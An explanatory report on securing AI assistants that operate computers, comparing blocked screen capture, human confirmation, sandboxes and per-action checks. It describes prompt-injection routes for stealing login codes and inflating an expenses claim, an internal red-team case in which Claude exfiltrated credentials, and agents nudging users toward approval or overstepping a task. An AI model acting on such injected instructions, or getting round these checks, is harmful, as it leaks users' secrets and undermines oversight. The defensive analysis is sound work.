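Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it on the computer so that the user can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and withdrew it after an outcry over security. In April 2025, it released a revised version for Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers built for AI features. This version saves screenshots only if the user turns it on.

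Signal, an encrypted messaging application, began blocking Recall the following month. Its announcement, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), argues that the revised version of Recall still put messages at risk and that Microsoft had given developers no specific control for keeping their applications out of it. Signal therefore turned on the general Windows setting against screen capture by default on Windows 11. Screenshots of Signal now come out blank there, including those the user takes on purpose. jlund compares the method to the copy protection that stops people from capturing films, except that it works in the user's favour.

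Microsoft maintains that users already have control. Its *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains that they can choose which applications and websites to leave out, such as their bank's. Microsoft also directs developers who want to keep content out of Recall to the same Windows setting that Signal uses, so the disagreement is over the default rather than the method. Under Microsoft's arrangement, someone who turns Recall on must also remember to exclude Signal, whereas Signal blocks Recall from capturing messages unless the user removes the protection.

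The default matters most to the sender of a message. Signal's setting works only on the computer where it is turned on, so the sender depends on the recipient's settings and cannot change them. Blocking by default protects messages to every recipient who never opens the settings menu, which is probably most of them. Signal's *Screen Security* help page still lists blocking as the default on Windows 11.

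Other developers followed. TechSpot's *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall* (2025) reports that the Brave browser would block Recall by default from version 1.81, using a different Windows function. Microsoft publishes separate Recall guidance for browsers, and Recall already leaves out their private windows. jlund wants private messages treated with at least as much caution. In the announcement, jlund also asks the makers of operating systems, especially those that ship AI agents, to let developers refuse system-level AI access to sensitive information. Signal would stop supporting a platform on which it could not keep its privacy promises.

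Blocking every capture can harm users who depend on assistive technology. jlund acknowledges that screen readers and magnifiers may not work correctly while the setting is on, and blames Microsoft for offering nothing more precise. Users can turn the setting off in Signal's privacy menu, which first displays a warning and asks for confirmation. Turning it off also lets Recall capture Signal's window if they have Recall turned on.

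Android's sensitive-data marking avoids that drawback, because declared accessibility tools keep their access while other programs lose it. But somebody has to decide which programs count as accessibility tools, and Apple faces the same problem with its entitlement for assistive technology. A blind customer might prefer a general AI assistant that can describe a banking screen and fill in a form. The marking blocks that assistant unless its maker declares it an accessibility tool, and if the maker does, Google has to judge whether a product with mostly sighted users qualifies.

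### The Doubao phone

Chinese companies went further than hiding windows in December 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had launched a phone with the manufacturer ZTE, the nubia M153, whose system includes ByteDance's AI assistant Doubao. According to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025), Doubao has elevated permissions and operates the phone much as a person would. The user states a goal, and Doubao taps through the applications needed to reach it.

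The phone was unveiled on 1 December, and within days its users reported trouble with WeChat, the messaging and payments application that much of China depends on. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, report that WeChat displayed an error about an abnormal "login environment" and logged users out when they tried to run it through Doubao. Two major banking applications reportedly blocked the assistant as well. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, so did Alibaba's shopping application, Taobao, and its payments arm, Alipay. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) adds Alibaba's ticketing and second-hand sales applications to the list.

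Refusing a login stops an assistant whether it relies on screenshots, the accessibility tree or simulated taps, because the account never opens. It is also a much blunter measure than a blank window, since a user who cannot log in to WeChat loses their own access to it on that phone.

WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls, which is plausible. In Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), the college's cybersecurity specialist Yeoh Chai Yeow attributes the trouble to Doubao's simulated taps. Malware that takes over a phone also injects touches, so a system designed to detect such malware could react to Doubao even if no one at Tencent, WeChat's owner, had set out to stop a rival.

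On 5 December the Doubao team announced limits on using the assistant in financial applications and some games, and to collect rewards that applications offer for activity, according to TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025). In a fuller version of the statement, reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2025), the team said that Doubao already asked for the user's authorisation before sensitive operations, but that it was suspending the assistant's use of banking and payment applications as a precaution and hoped to agree on rules with their makers. ByteDance also called for the protection of users' lawful right to use AI, according to China Daily (2025). A source told TechNode that media reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives were untrue.

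The companies also had commercial reasons to resist. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) presents the assistant as a challenge to app-based business models. Someone who has Doubao order a kettle from Taobao may never look at the other goods that Taobao promotes. Alibaba would have had that reason to keep Doubao out even if the assistant had been perfectly safe. The blocks cannot show whether safety or commerce mattered more, because both motives lead to the same action. Better evidence would be whether WeChat and Taobao accept the same simulated taps from Tencent's and Alibaba's own assistants.

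### Overriding a user who has agreed

The most general objection, suggested by ByteDance's appeal to users' rights, is that developers rather than users decide what an assistant can see. A person may want an assistant to read their bank balance and may have accepted the risk, but Android's secure-window flag and the Windows setting give that person no way to allow this unless the developer adds a switch, as Signal did. A shop could also use these settings to hide its prices from an assistant that compares them. Google recommends its sensitive-data marking for login pages, payments and personal or financial data, but developers decide where to apply it.

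Signal's protective default, which users can turn off, seems best for most applications because it leaves the final choice with the user. It works less well for messages, where one participant can turn off a protection that the other relies on. Removing the switch would better protect the other participant but would leave some disabled users unable to read their own conversations. Signal cannot fully serve both groups as long as the Windows setting treats a magnifier and Recall alike.

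### The receipt with the bank and the messages hidden

Suppose the user is copying the receipt on a Windows computer and the messaging app hides its window from screenshots. The first screenshot shows the email, the expenses form and an empty rectangle where the login code was. An assistant that works only from screenshots could not obey an instruction in the email to forward the code from that window. One that also reads the accessibility tree might still find the code. The code could appear in a notification too, which is a separate window that the app's setting may not cover.

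The bank's page is harder to hide because it is open in a browser. A program can apply the Windows setting only to its own windows, so the bank depends on the browser's developers to hide the page. If they do, the assistant cannot read the balance or find the "transfer" button, though a misplaced click could still land on the page. If the expenses form is open in another tab of the same window, hiding the window also hides the form.

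The protection also causes problems when something unexpected happens during the task. If the expenses application signs the user out and asks for a login code, the assistant sees a blank window where the code should be, and the user has to come back and type it in.

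## The view that a person should approve consequential actions

Access scopes and hidden windows limit what an assistant can reach, but they do little to limit what it does there. To have a receipt copied from an email, a user has to let the assistant into the mail program, which can also send email. On this view, the assistant may read, scroll and fill in forms freely, but before doing anything consequential it must stop for an action confirmation, a pause in which a person approves or refuses that particular action.

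Supporters of this view argue that harm often depends on the action and its details, not on the application. Reading a bank balance and emptying the account happen on the same website. Sending a receipt to the accounts department is routine, but almost identical clicks could send it to a stranger. The user knows which recipient they meant, and asking them just before the click lets them refuse in time to prevent the harm.

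Some mistakes are also hard to undo. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, a 2025 safety document for an early browser agent, gives this as one reason for asking for approval before critical actions. In May 2026 Google was still advising developers to avoid computer use for tasks where serious errors could not be corrected. Asking for approval is less drastic, because the assistant can still do the preparation.

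### Google's safety decisions

An action that Google's model proposes can come with a safety decision: allowed, blocked or confirmation required. If confirmation is required, the developer's program must ask the user. If the user says yes, the program performs the action and returns an acknowledgement to Google with the result. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, a guide for business customers, says that a response with no safety decision also counts as allowed, so the program treats a risky action that Google's system misses the same way as a safe one.

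Google lists seven categories that help to determine whether an action needs confirmation:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, retail checkout and regulated goods |
| Sensitive data modification | Unauthorised changes to health, financial or government records |
| Communication tools | Emails, chat messages and drafts |
| Account creation | Registering new accounts on websites |
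| Data modification | Changes to files, data sharing and deletion |
| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service and binding contracts |

The consequences vary. Google may block a payment outright, for example, while a cookie banner requires the user to take over.

Developers can switch categories off. Google's guide says this applies to "select policies", and its example disables data modification for an assistant that archives old log files, which might otherwise keep stopping to ask. However, the technical specification, Google's *Gemini API*, lets developers disable all seven categories, including financial transactions. A disabled category may still trigger confirmation requests. *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation, records that Google added a warning about this in June and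 told developers to keep handling the requests. Developers therefore cannot tell from the settings alone exactly when users will have to confirm something.

The bigger weakness is that confirmation depends on the developer's program. Google Cloud says its terms of service forbid developers to bypass a request for human confirmation. But the acknowledgement is only a field that the program fills in, which it can do without asking anyone. Two published samples, if used unchanged, produce an assistant that never asks for confirmation. The confirmation function in Google's own guide is a placeholder that the developer has to replace. It prints an explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a recipe for developers, acknowledges OpenAI's safety checks automatically unless the developer changes a setting.

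### Fixed and model-judged triggers

A developer can write code that requests approval whenever a certain condition holds, such as a click on a button labelled "Send", or a model can judge whether an action is risky. Google's safety decisions are judgements of this kind, made by a system separate from the model that chooses the actions. Codex also relies partly on judgement, and OpenAI tells users only that it "may" ask before sensitive or disruptive actions.

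A model's judgement can cover situations that no developer foresaw, and it can avoid pointless questions. Google suggests that developers instruct the model to complete all the preparation and then stop before the final "Send" or "Submit". The suggested instruction also requires the model to get permission before logging in to any account, using saved passwords or "transferring user data between systems". Code that applied that last rule literally would interrupt the assistant as it copied the receipt's total into the expenses form. A sensible model would probably carry on, because the user had asked it to copy the total.

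The model that decides when to request approval has also read the merchant's email. An injected instruction that gets it to forward a login code might also get it to treat forwarding codes as routine and skip the request. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce consent in their own software and to use instructions to the model only as a supplement. It also says that neither the model's request to act nor any text on the screen counts as the user's permission.

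A model can also say that it is confirming an action with the user when the program has received no safety check to present. In *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about an older preview model, a developer reports that this happened when the action was only a screenshot. The list of safety checks was empty, so the developer had nothing to acknowledge and did not know how to continue.

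OpenAI divides risky actions into three levels:

- The user must take over for the last step of changing a password, and for getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall.
- The program must always ask immediately before deleting data, installing software, making a payment, changing account permissions, or sending or submitting anything on the user's behalf.
- Permission in the original request can be enough for logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file or renaming one.

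These rules are specific enough to put into code, but the code has to work out which button each click will press. It also has to check typing actions, because Google's interface has an option to press Enter after typing, which submits many web forms without a click on "Submit".

Approval is harder still when the model acts by writing scripts. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate a computer this way, with short scripts that can each perform many actions. OpenAI's sample code prints each script and asks the user to type "yes" before running it. A programmer might spot the line that sends an email, but most people would be approving something they cannot read. OpenAI describes this prompt as a conservative demonstration and tells developers to build the rules for particular actions into the functions that the script calls. The script then stops when it reaches the function that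 sends the email, and the user can approve or reject that email alone.

### Handing over, watching and stopping

An assistant can hand control to the user for the risky step instead of asking for approval. Google suggests this for confirming a transaction on Android. It has an advantage over a confirmation prompt because the user sees the actual amount and payee on the application's own payment screen and presses the button personally. The user still has to check those details, because the assistant may have filled them in.

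Some steps must be handed to the user because the assistant cannot do them. OpenAI bars Codex from the Mac's security prompts, so even a model that has accepted an injected instruction cannot skip the user's approval there. Google shows developers how to build something similar by removing the "click" action from the model's options and adding a function that returns control to the user. The model then has no way to click, but it still judges when to call the function.

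A live preview lets the user catch mistakes before the assistant asks for approval. In a booking demonstration from OpenAI, the user watches the browser while the assistant fills in a fictional reservation. The user can take control, give it back or stop the run, and the assistant asks for approval before it submits the booking. If the assistant chooses the wrong month, the user might notice several steps before that request appears.

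Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 products and prototypes in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and identified a stricter version, which they call "watch mode". In this mode, the assistant requires the user's direct supervision on sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email client. OpenAI's Operator also stopped taking its regular screenshots in watch mode, which limited what it saw as well as what it did. The mode depends on the software recognising a sensitive page, and Feng and colleagues caution that a user who is present may not be paying attention.

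They also distinguish interrupting an assistant from taking over its work. Pressing Escape, which Claude Code reserves as an emergency stop, is an interruption. Anthropic says the key works from any application, and that a notification reminds the user of it the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn.

A stop key is useful when an assistant makes a mistake slowly, for example by working through the wrong folder. It is much less useful when a single click submits a claim, because the claim is sent before the user can react. Feng and colleagues note that a stop control also has to deal with actions already in progress, by aborting them, finishing the current step or undoing what it can. A sent email usually cannot be undone, so it needs approval beforehand.

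### What a confirmation should show

Google's guide gives an example of a confirmation request with the explanation "Must check check-box". The user cannot tell whether the box subscribes them to a newsletter or commits them to a contract. OpenAI, by contrast, says a request to share data should state what the data is, who will receive it and why. For a payment, the user should see the amount and the payee; for an email, the recipient's address, the full text and any attachments; and for a web form, the contents of the fields and the site that will receive them.

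These details should come from the action itself wherever possible, because the model's description of the action may be wrong. In an example in Google Cloud's guide, the model encounters a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, and writes that the checkbox is at x = 95, y = 98, but proposes a click at x = 60, y = 100. On the 1920-pixel-wide screen in the guide's sample code, the two points are about 67 pixels apart. The model's explanation also asks the user to complete the test, but if the user answers "yes", the sample program clicks the box itself. The confirmation prompt leaves out the proposed click, and the program prints its position only after the user has answered.

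No attacker was involved there. When an instruction has been injected, the description is even weaker evidence, because the model that accepted the instruction also writes the description. It could describe the action as "Send the receipt to accounts" when the address field contains somebody else's address. Feng and colleagues raise the related concerns that an agent's visible reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision and that agents might subtly nudge users towards approval.

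When the model proposes typing, the program can display the exact text, because the proposed action includes it. A proposed click contains little besides coordinates and an intent, so the program has to read the button's label and the nearby fields from the page or the accessibility tree. If it cannot read them, it can show the user an unaltered picture of that part of the screen. It should take the destination from the browser's address bar, since the owner of a fraudulent site can write any name at the top of the page. The model's stated intent is still worth showing beside these facts, because a mismatch is a reason to refuse.

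Approval should also apply only to what the user saw. A page can change while the user is reading the request, moving another button to the same coordinates. A sample program from OpenAI therefore checks again, just before clicking, that the permitted control is still in position. Similarly, if an amount in a form changes after the user approves it, the program should ask again.

### The one approval in the receipt task

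Suppose the merchant's receipt is for £42.50. The assistant opens the email and copies the total, the date and the merchant's name into the expenses form. None of this needs separate approval, because the user asked for it and can still correct the form. Attaching a copy of the receipt is an upload, which OpenAI's rules allow the assistant to do without asking again if the original request permitted it.

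Submitting the claim is different because it makes a statement to the employer in the user's name. OpenAI's rules always require confirmation for this step. Google's categories are less clear, because an expenses claim is not obviously a payment, a message or a change to a financial record. A developer using Google's model should therefore add a fixed trigger for confirmation, which has to cover the Enter key as well as the submit button. If the model proposes several actions at once, the program should run the harmless ones and stop before the submission.

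The request should then show the amount (£42.50), the date, the merchant, the attached file and the address of the expenses site, all read from the form and the browser. The user can compare these with the receipt in a few seconds. If they approve, the program checks that nothing has changed and submits the claim once.

If the merchant's email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the login code, and the model follows it, a rule that requires approval for sending email triggers a second request. This request shows an unfamiliar email address and a six-digit code, which should surprise someone who only wanted a receipt copied, if they read it. An attacker could avoid that rule by having the assistant open a web address containing the code, which sends the code to whoever runs the site. OpenAI counts opening such an address as sharing the data, so the program also has to check the addresses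 the assistant visits. These requests don't keep the code from the model, which already has it from the first screenshot.

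## The view that the assistant should work in a separate environment

Supporters of a separate environment want to run the assistant in a sandbox. Whoever sets up the sandbox decides beforehand what the assistant can reach, and that limit holds whatever the model does later. If the assistant had its own desktop showing only the receipt and the expenses form, it would have no login code to forward, and the user would not have to spot a suspicious approval request.

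### A limit that does not depend on the model

In its May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic divides the risk of an AI agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A sandbox can rule out some actions completely, which training and filters cannot do because they only change what a model tends to do. For example, the assistant cannot leak a password that never enters the sandbox, even if the user is careless, an attacker interferes or the model looks for a shortcut.

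In an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a colleague's routine request, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic's defences against prompt injection rely on what the user intends, and here the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the file out of Claude's reach would still have protected the credentials. One prompt from a researcher who knew the product is a poor guide to how often Claude fails in ordinary use, but it shows a kind of attack that better detection of injected text would not stop.

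Harm can also come from an assistant that is trying to finish its task. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), which announces a sandboxing system for Windows, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may need to read the live server's configuration, and it may conclude that the quickest solution is to change it, which could break the site. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," Microsoft writes. The developer or the organisation sets the boundary, and the agent cannot widen it.

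An assistant also needs less supervision when people trust the boundary around it. Permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, because Claude could do most of its work inside without asking. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar trade-off with an agent for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, and giving it permanent credentials to preserve its autonomy raised the risk. Microsoft moved the controls into the software environment around the model.

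### Kinds of isolation, from lightest to heaviest

Sandboxes differ in how much of the computer the assistant still shares with the user. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or use the network. A fault in a shared kernel could let a program escape its sandbox.

| Kind | What the assistant has to itself | What it still shares | Main cost |
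|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules on files and network | Account, desktop and kernel | Little delay, but little protection for open applications |
| Separate account and desktop | Login, windows, clipboard and input | Kernel and many installed applications | The user has to share files and sign in to services again |
| Container | A view of files, processes and network | Kernel | Someone has to build a graphical desktop inside it |
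| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | The physical machine | Start-up time, memory and a second set of applications |

Claude Code uses a process sandbox, a set of rules that the operating system applies to one program and any programs it starts. Commands can read files, but they can write only inside the project folder and by default cannot use the network. This works well for typed commands but would do little to restrain an assistant that operates the screen, because it could send email by clicking "Send" in an open mail window, without a network connection of its own.

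Microsoft's Execution Containers offer process sandboxes for coding agents and "session isolation" for agents that need their own desktop. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that each Windows session has its own desktop, clipboard and set of input devices. This separation makes it harder for an agent to type into the user's windows or read something the user has copied.

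A container gives a group of programs their own view of the files, processes and network, but runs them on the host computer's kernel. In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. An extra layer of software called gVisor handles most of the code's requests before they reach the kernel. The container holds none of the user's files, so Claude can do little damage there, but it can also do little on the user's behalf.

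In *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), Microsoft argues that agents operating a graphical interface should have their own computing environment instead of sharing a person's. It rents complete cloud PCs to organisations for their agents. If an attacker takes over a cloud PC, the organisation can discard it, and the user's own computer is unaffected. Even a program that has taken over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Microsoft also plans to add "micro-VMs", which use smaller system images to reduce overhead, and cites research showing that AI models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes.

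The order in the table is approximate. For example, a container that can access the user's entire home folder protects less than a carefully configured separate account.

### Windows agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft announced agent accounts in October 2025 together with Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks and types in Windows applications. The agent has a standard account, without an administrator's powers, and works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares giving the agent's account a file to sharing the file with a relative or colleague who uses the same computer. Because Windows treats the agent as another user, people trying to shut down have seen the warning "Someone else is still using this PC", according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

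Because the agent has its own account, ordinary Windows file permissions apply to it, and Windows can record its actions separately from the user's. Microsoft also promises to defend the workspace as a recognised security boundary. It makes no such promise for the Windows setting that hides a window from screenshots.

Agents in the workspace can still reach a lot of personal material. They can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, once the feature was turned on, Windows granted read and write access to these folders when an agent needed it. Later preview versions ask for consent, and the user can choose for each agent whether Windows always allows access, asks every time or never allows it. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user who lets an agent fetch a receipt from Downloads also gives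 it access to any tax returns in Documents.

The agent can open any application that is installed for all users of the computer. Limiting its access requires installing applications only for particular accounts. The agent can use the browser without necessarily being signed in to the user's websites, because browsers usually store those sessions in the user's profile, outside the six folders. For the expenses site, the user would probably have to take over the workspace and sign in again.

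An administrator must switch the feature on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. The workspace was in private preview in November 2025, when Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) also introduced a separate Agent ID for auditing. Microsoft does not appear to have made the workspace generally available by early December 2026.

Execution Containers have moved faster, from an early preview in June 2026 to general availability in October. However, Microsoft planned the first release of session isolation only for non-interactive sessions, which do not suit an assistant that has to see a desktop and click on it. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that companies would "soon" be able to manage process containers through Intune, Microsoft's service for administering work computers.

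Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, reports that Microsoft presented Execution Containers at its Ignite conference in November as a framework for governing agents in companies. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, found that almost all the Intune and Windows 365 announcements were still previews, including the controls that confine approved agents to these containers. Windows users therefore seem to have a finished way to contain the commands an agent runs on their own computers, but are still without one for its clicks.

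### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for office work, because most office workers can't judge whether a command is dangerous. The company wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval.

The virtual machine runs Linux inside the user's Mac or Windows PC. The user picks a workspace folder and Cowork mounts it, so the folder appears inside the virtual machine while its files stay on the computer's disk. Code running in the virtual machine can access nothing on the user's computer except that folder and one that holds Claude's settings.

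Mounted folders can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only would suit a folder of receipts, because code could read the totals without altering them. The no-delete mode stops code from removing files, but the code can presumably still replace their contents. Because links inside a mounted folder can lead to files elsewhere, Cowork must work out where each link goes before checking whether the code may open it. Companies can restrict which folders their employees mount.

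Credentials such as passwords stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store. The virtual machine gets a session token that has fewer rights than the user's login and can expire or be revoked separately. Cowork also checks outgoing connections against a list of permitted destinations (egress control). The list has to include Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work, and data can still leave through a permitted destination. Two of the virtual machine's six main protections operate outside its kernel, so they would keep working even if Claude gained full control inside the machine.

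Cowork's agent loop originally ran in the virtual machine too. No program outside could make exceptions to the rules, which Anthropic considered an advantage over Claude Code. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. But when Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the host, where Claude can still respond and help find the fault. Code still runs inside the virtual machine, under the same limits on files and network connections, so Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

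That is a fair judgement about code, but Claude also acts in other ways. Anthropic moved local connectors, programs on the user's computer that link Claude to other software, out of the virtual machine as well. They were hard to audit there and tended to break after updates, and some had to run on the host to reach a local database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs. If a connector can read the user's mailbox, the limit on mounted folders does not protect the mail.

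Outsiders can judge this design only because Anthropic described it. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust it. Willison praises Anthropic's account as an exception. Anthropic has also published the code of the sandbox that Claude Code uses.

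### Screen control outside the sandbox

Cowork's screen control operates outside its virtual machine. Anthropic tells users that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications" when Claude operates the desktop. In a single task, Claude might run a script with access to only one folder and then click in the user's real mail program, where every message is available. Only the approvals, the blocklist and the other safeguards in Anthropic's software and model limit those clicks.

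An action in one application can also affect another. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude, but it cannot stop the link from opening or the address from carrying data to the site. If the mail program were inside a virtual machine, the link would open in the browser there, under the virtual machine's network rules.

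On macOS 15 and later, Claude works in background windows by default, so the user and the assistant can look at different windows. This resembles a separate desktop, but it is mainly a convenience, because the windows belong to the user's own applications, which run in the user's account with the same files and signed-in sessions. An email Claude sends from one of these windows comes from the user's address.

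Android's virtual display and the Windows agent workspace also let the assistant work at the same time as the user, but the operating system keeps the assistant and the user apart. With background windows, that separation depends on Anthropic's software working, and the user can turn the separation off by choosing "Full control" in the settings.

### How much access the tasks use

Most of what an assistant can reach on an ordinary desktop is irrelevant to its task. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TClone* on tasks from OSWorld, a set of 369 tests in browsers, office programs and other desktop software. An unrestricted system offered over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, the requests that programs can make to the kernel. An AI agent used about 100 of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files. A person doing the same tasks also needed only a small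 part of the system.

These measurements support least privilege, because a much tighter boundary would still have let the agent do its work. They are less useful for judging how much harm the agent could do inside that boundary, because files differ so much in value. Websites use cookies to recognise signed-in users, so a thief might want the browser's cookie file more than almost anything else on the disk, but a browsing task may well need that file.

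TClone is an experimental system that gives the agent a copy of the user's live workspace, including open windows and running programs. The agent works in the copy, inside a container, and the user can keep or discard the result. Copying is fast because the original and the copy share their data until one of them changes it. On complete tasks, TClone was up to 1.9 times as fast as a system that cloned virtual machines and 1.5 times as fast as CRIU, a tool that saves and restores containers. With either of those methods, copying took so long that the AI model accounted for less than half of the running time. TClone made 16 simultaneous copies in about 10 seconds, while CRIU took more than 50.

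An exact copy of the workspace would include the user's saved credentials and signed-in websites. TClone therefore restricts each copy to a profile of what a person used when operating the same applications. The agent does not help write these profiles, so an injected instruction cannot add a private folder to them. The profiles also omit some things an agent legitimately needs, such as automation scripts that people don't use. Huang and colleagues would write separate rules for installing software or changing system settings.

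Discarding the copy can undo damage to a document, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment. Huang and colleagues propose delaying actions like these, restricting the copy's network access, or asking for approval before anything takes effect outside it.

### What isolation costs

People want a screen-reading assistant because it can use the applications they are already signed in to. An assistant confined to an empty virtual machine is very safe, but it can't file an expenses claim. Each application the user adds makes the assistant more useful and also lets it do more on the user's behalf. If the user signs in to their email inside the virtual machine, the assistant can read all of their mail and send messages from their account. The hypervisor still protects the files on the host computer, but it doesn't control what the mail service allows a signed-in user to do. For online accounts,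 which ones the user signs in to matters more than how strong the sandbox is.

Using a different computer does not remove this drawback. Huang and colleagues point out that a cloud workspace leaves the user's PC intact but requires the user to move their data to the provider, while a second PC is expensive and lacks the user's current work.

A service could reduce the authority that comes with signing in by giving the agent its own account. An employer might let that account draft expenses claims but not submit them. Microsoft is building agent identities for company systems, and Anthropic already gives Cowork's virtual machine a token with reduced rights. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should generally have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suspects the answer will be a mixture of the two. A separate identity works only where the service supports one, and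 a small expenses site may offer only the employee's own login.

Isolation also hides activity from a company's security software. Many employers install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. This software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears only as a single process. If code in the virtual machine began copying every file in the workspace, the software might miss it, though it would catch the same behaviour on the ordinary desktop. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

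Lighter isolation can make an agent easier to monitor. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement in which the agent stays in the user's session and only its tools and code run in containers. Windows can label the processes that the agent starts, and the company's security products still receive information about them. An employer that requires live monitoring may therefore have good reason to accept a weaker boundary.

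### What the receipt task needs inside

If the user gives the assistant a virtual machine with its own desktop, that machine needs a browser, the receipt and a signed-in session on the expenses site.

The easiest way to supply the receipt would be to put the mail program inside the virtual machine, but that would give the assistant access to the whole mailbox. The user can instead save the £42.50 receipt as a PDF in an otherwise empty folder and mount that folder read-only. This takes less than a minute, but the user has to find the receipt, which was part of the job they wanted to hand over. Someone who claims expenses every week could create a mailbox just for receipts and sign in to that one inside the virtual machine.

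The user should sign in to the expenses site while the assistant is paused. If the site requires a login code, the user can read it in the messaging app on the real desktop and type it in. The code is useless once the site has accepted it. Network rules can then block every destination except the expenses site and any service it needs for signing in. If the agent loop runs outside the virtual machine, as Cowork's now does, the virtual machine's desktop does not need a connection to the AI model.

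The bank and the messaging app stay outside the separate environment, so an instruction in the receipt to forward the latest login code would fail. But an instruction to claim £425 instead of £42.50 could still succeed, because the assistant needs the expenses form to do its job and the form accepts either amount.

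## The view that each action should be checked against the task

On this view, software should check each action against the user's request and block anything the request does not call for. In the receipt example, this could stop the false £425 claim, which a sandbox would let through. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue for deciding permission each time an agent uses a tool instead of granting broad trust at the start. A person who confirms actions makes the same comparison, but software can make it at every step without getting tired.

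### Clicks and structured calls

Software can compare an action with the task only if it can tell what the action will do, which is difficult when the action is a click at a pair of coordinates. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a click with a command to send an email, which specifies the recipient, subject and text.

Suppose the expenses service has a connector that accepts structured calls. The assistant could then file the claim with a single command:

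create_expense(merchant: "Northgate Stationers", date: 3 December 2026, amount: 42.50, currency: GBP)

A program can check this command field by field before the service receives it, and can reject it if the amount is 425. Filing the same claim through the screen takes several clicks and some typing, and none of those actions is labelled as part of an expenses claim.

Anthropic has Claude try connectors before the screen partly because they are more precise, and that precision also makes them easier to police.

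A structured call can still be wrong for the task. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to summarise product reviews. One review contains an attacker's instruction, which leads the agent to add a product to the shopping cart. Both the call that fetched the reviews and the one that filled the cart were valid, but the user had asked only for a summary. Calls therefore have to be checked against the user's request, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

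### Planning before reading the screen

Foerster and colleagues divide the work between two AI models. The planner first writes a complete program for the task from the user's request, and it never sees the screen. The second model looks at the screen and finds what the program needs, such as the location of the "Amount" field, but it cannot add a step. If the merchant's email contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward a login code, the second model may read it, but the program has no step that sends an email.

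Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to anticipate the screens that might appear. At each step, the program gets a description of the screen, checks it against an expected condition, and only then acts. For the receipt, it might check whether the expenses form is visible. If so, it finds the "Amount" field and clicks on it. If a login page has appeared instead, the program takes another branch, which might stop and call the user.

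These branches make the programs long. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches in an earlier test environment where agents used structured calls. Roughly half of a typical program consists of fallbacks that do not run.

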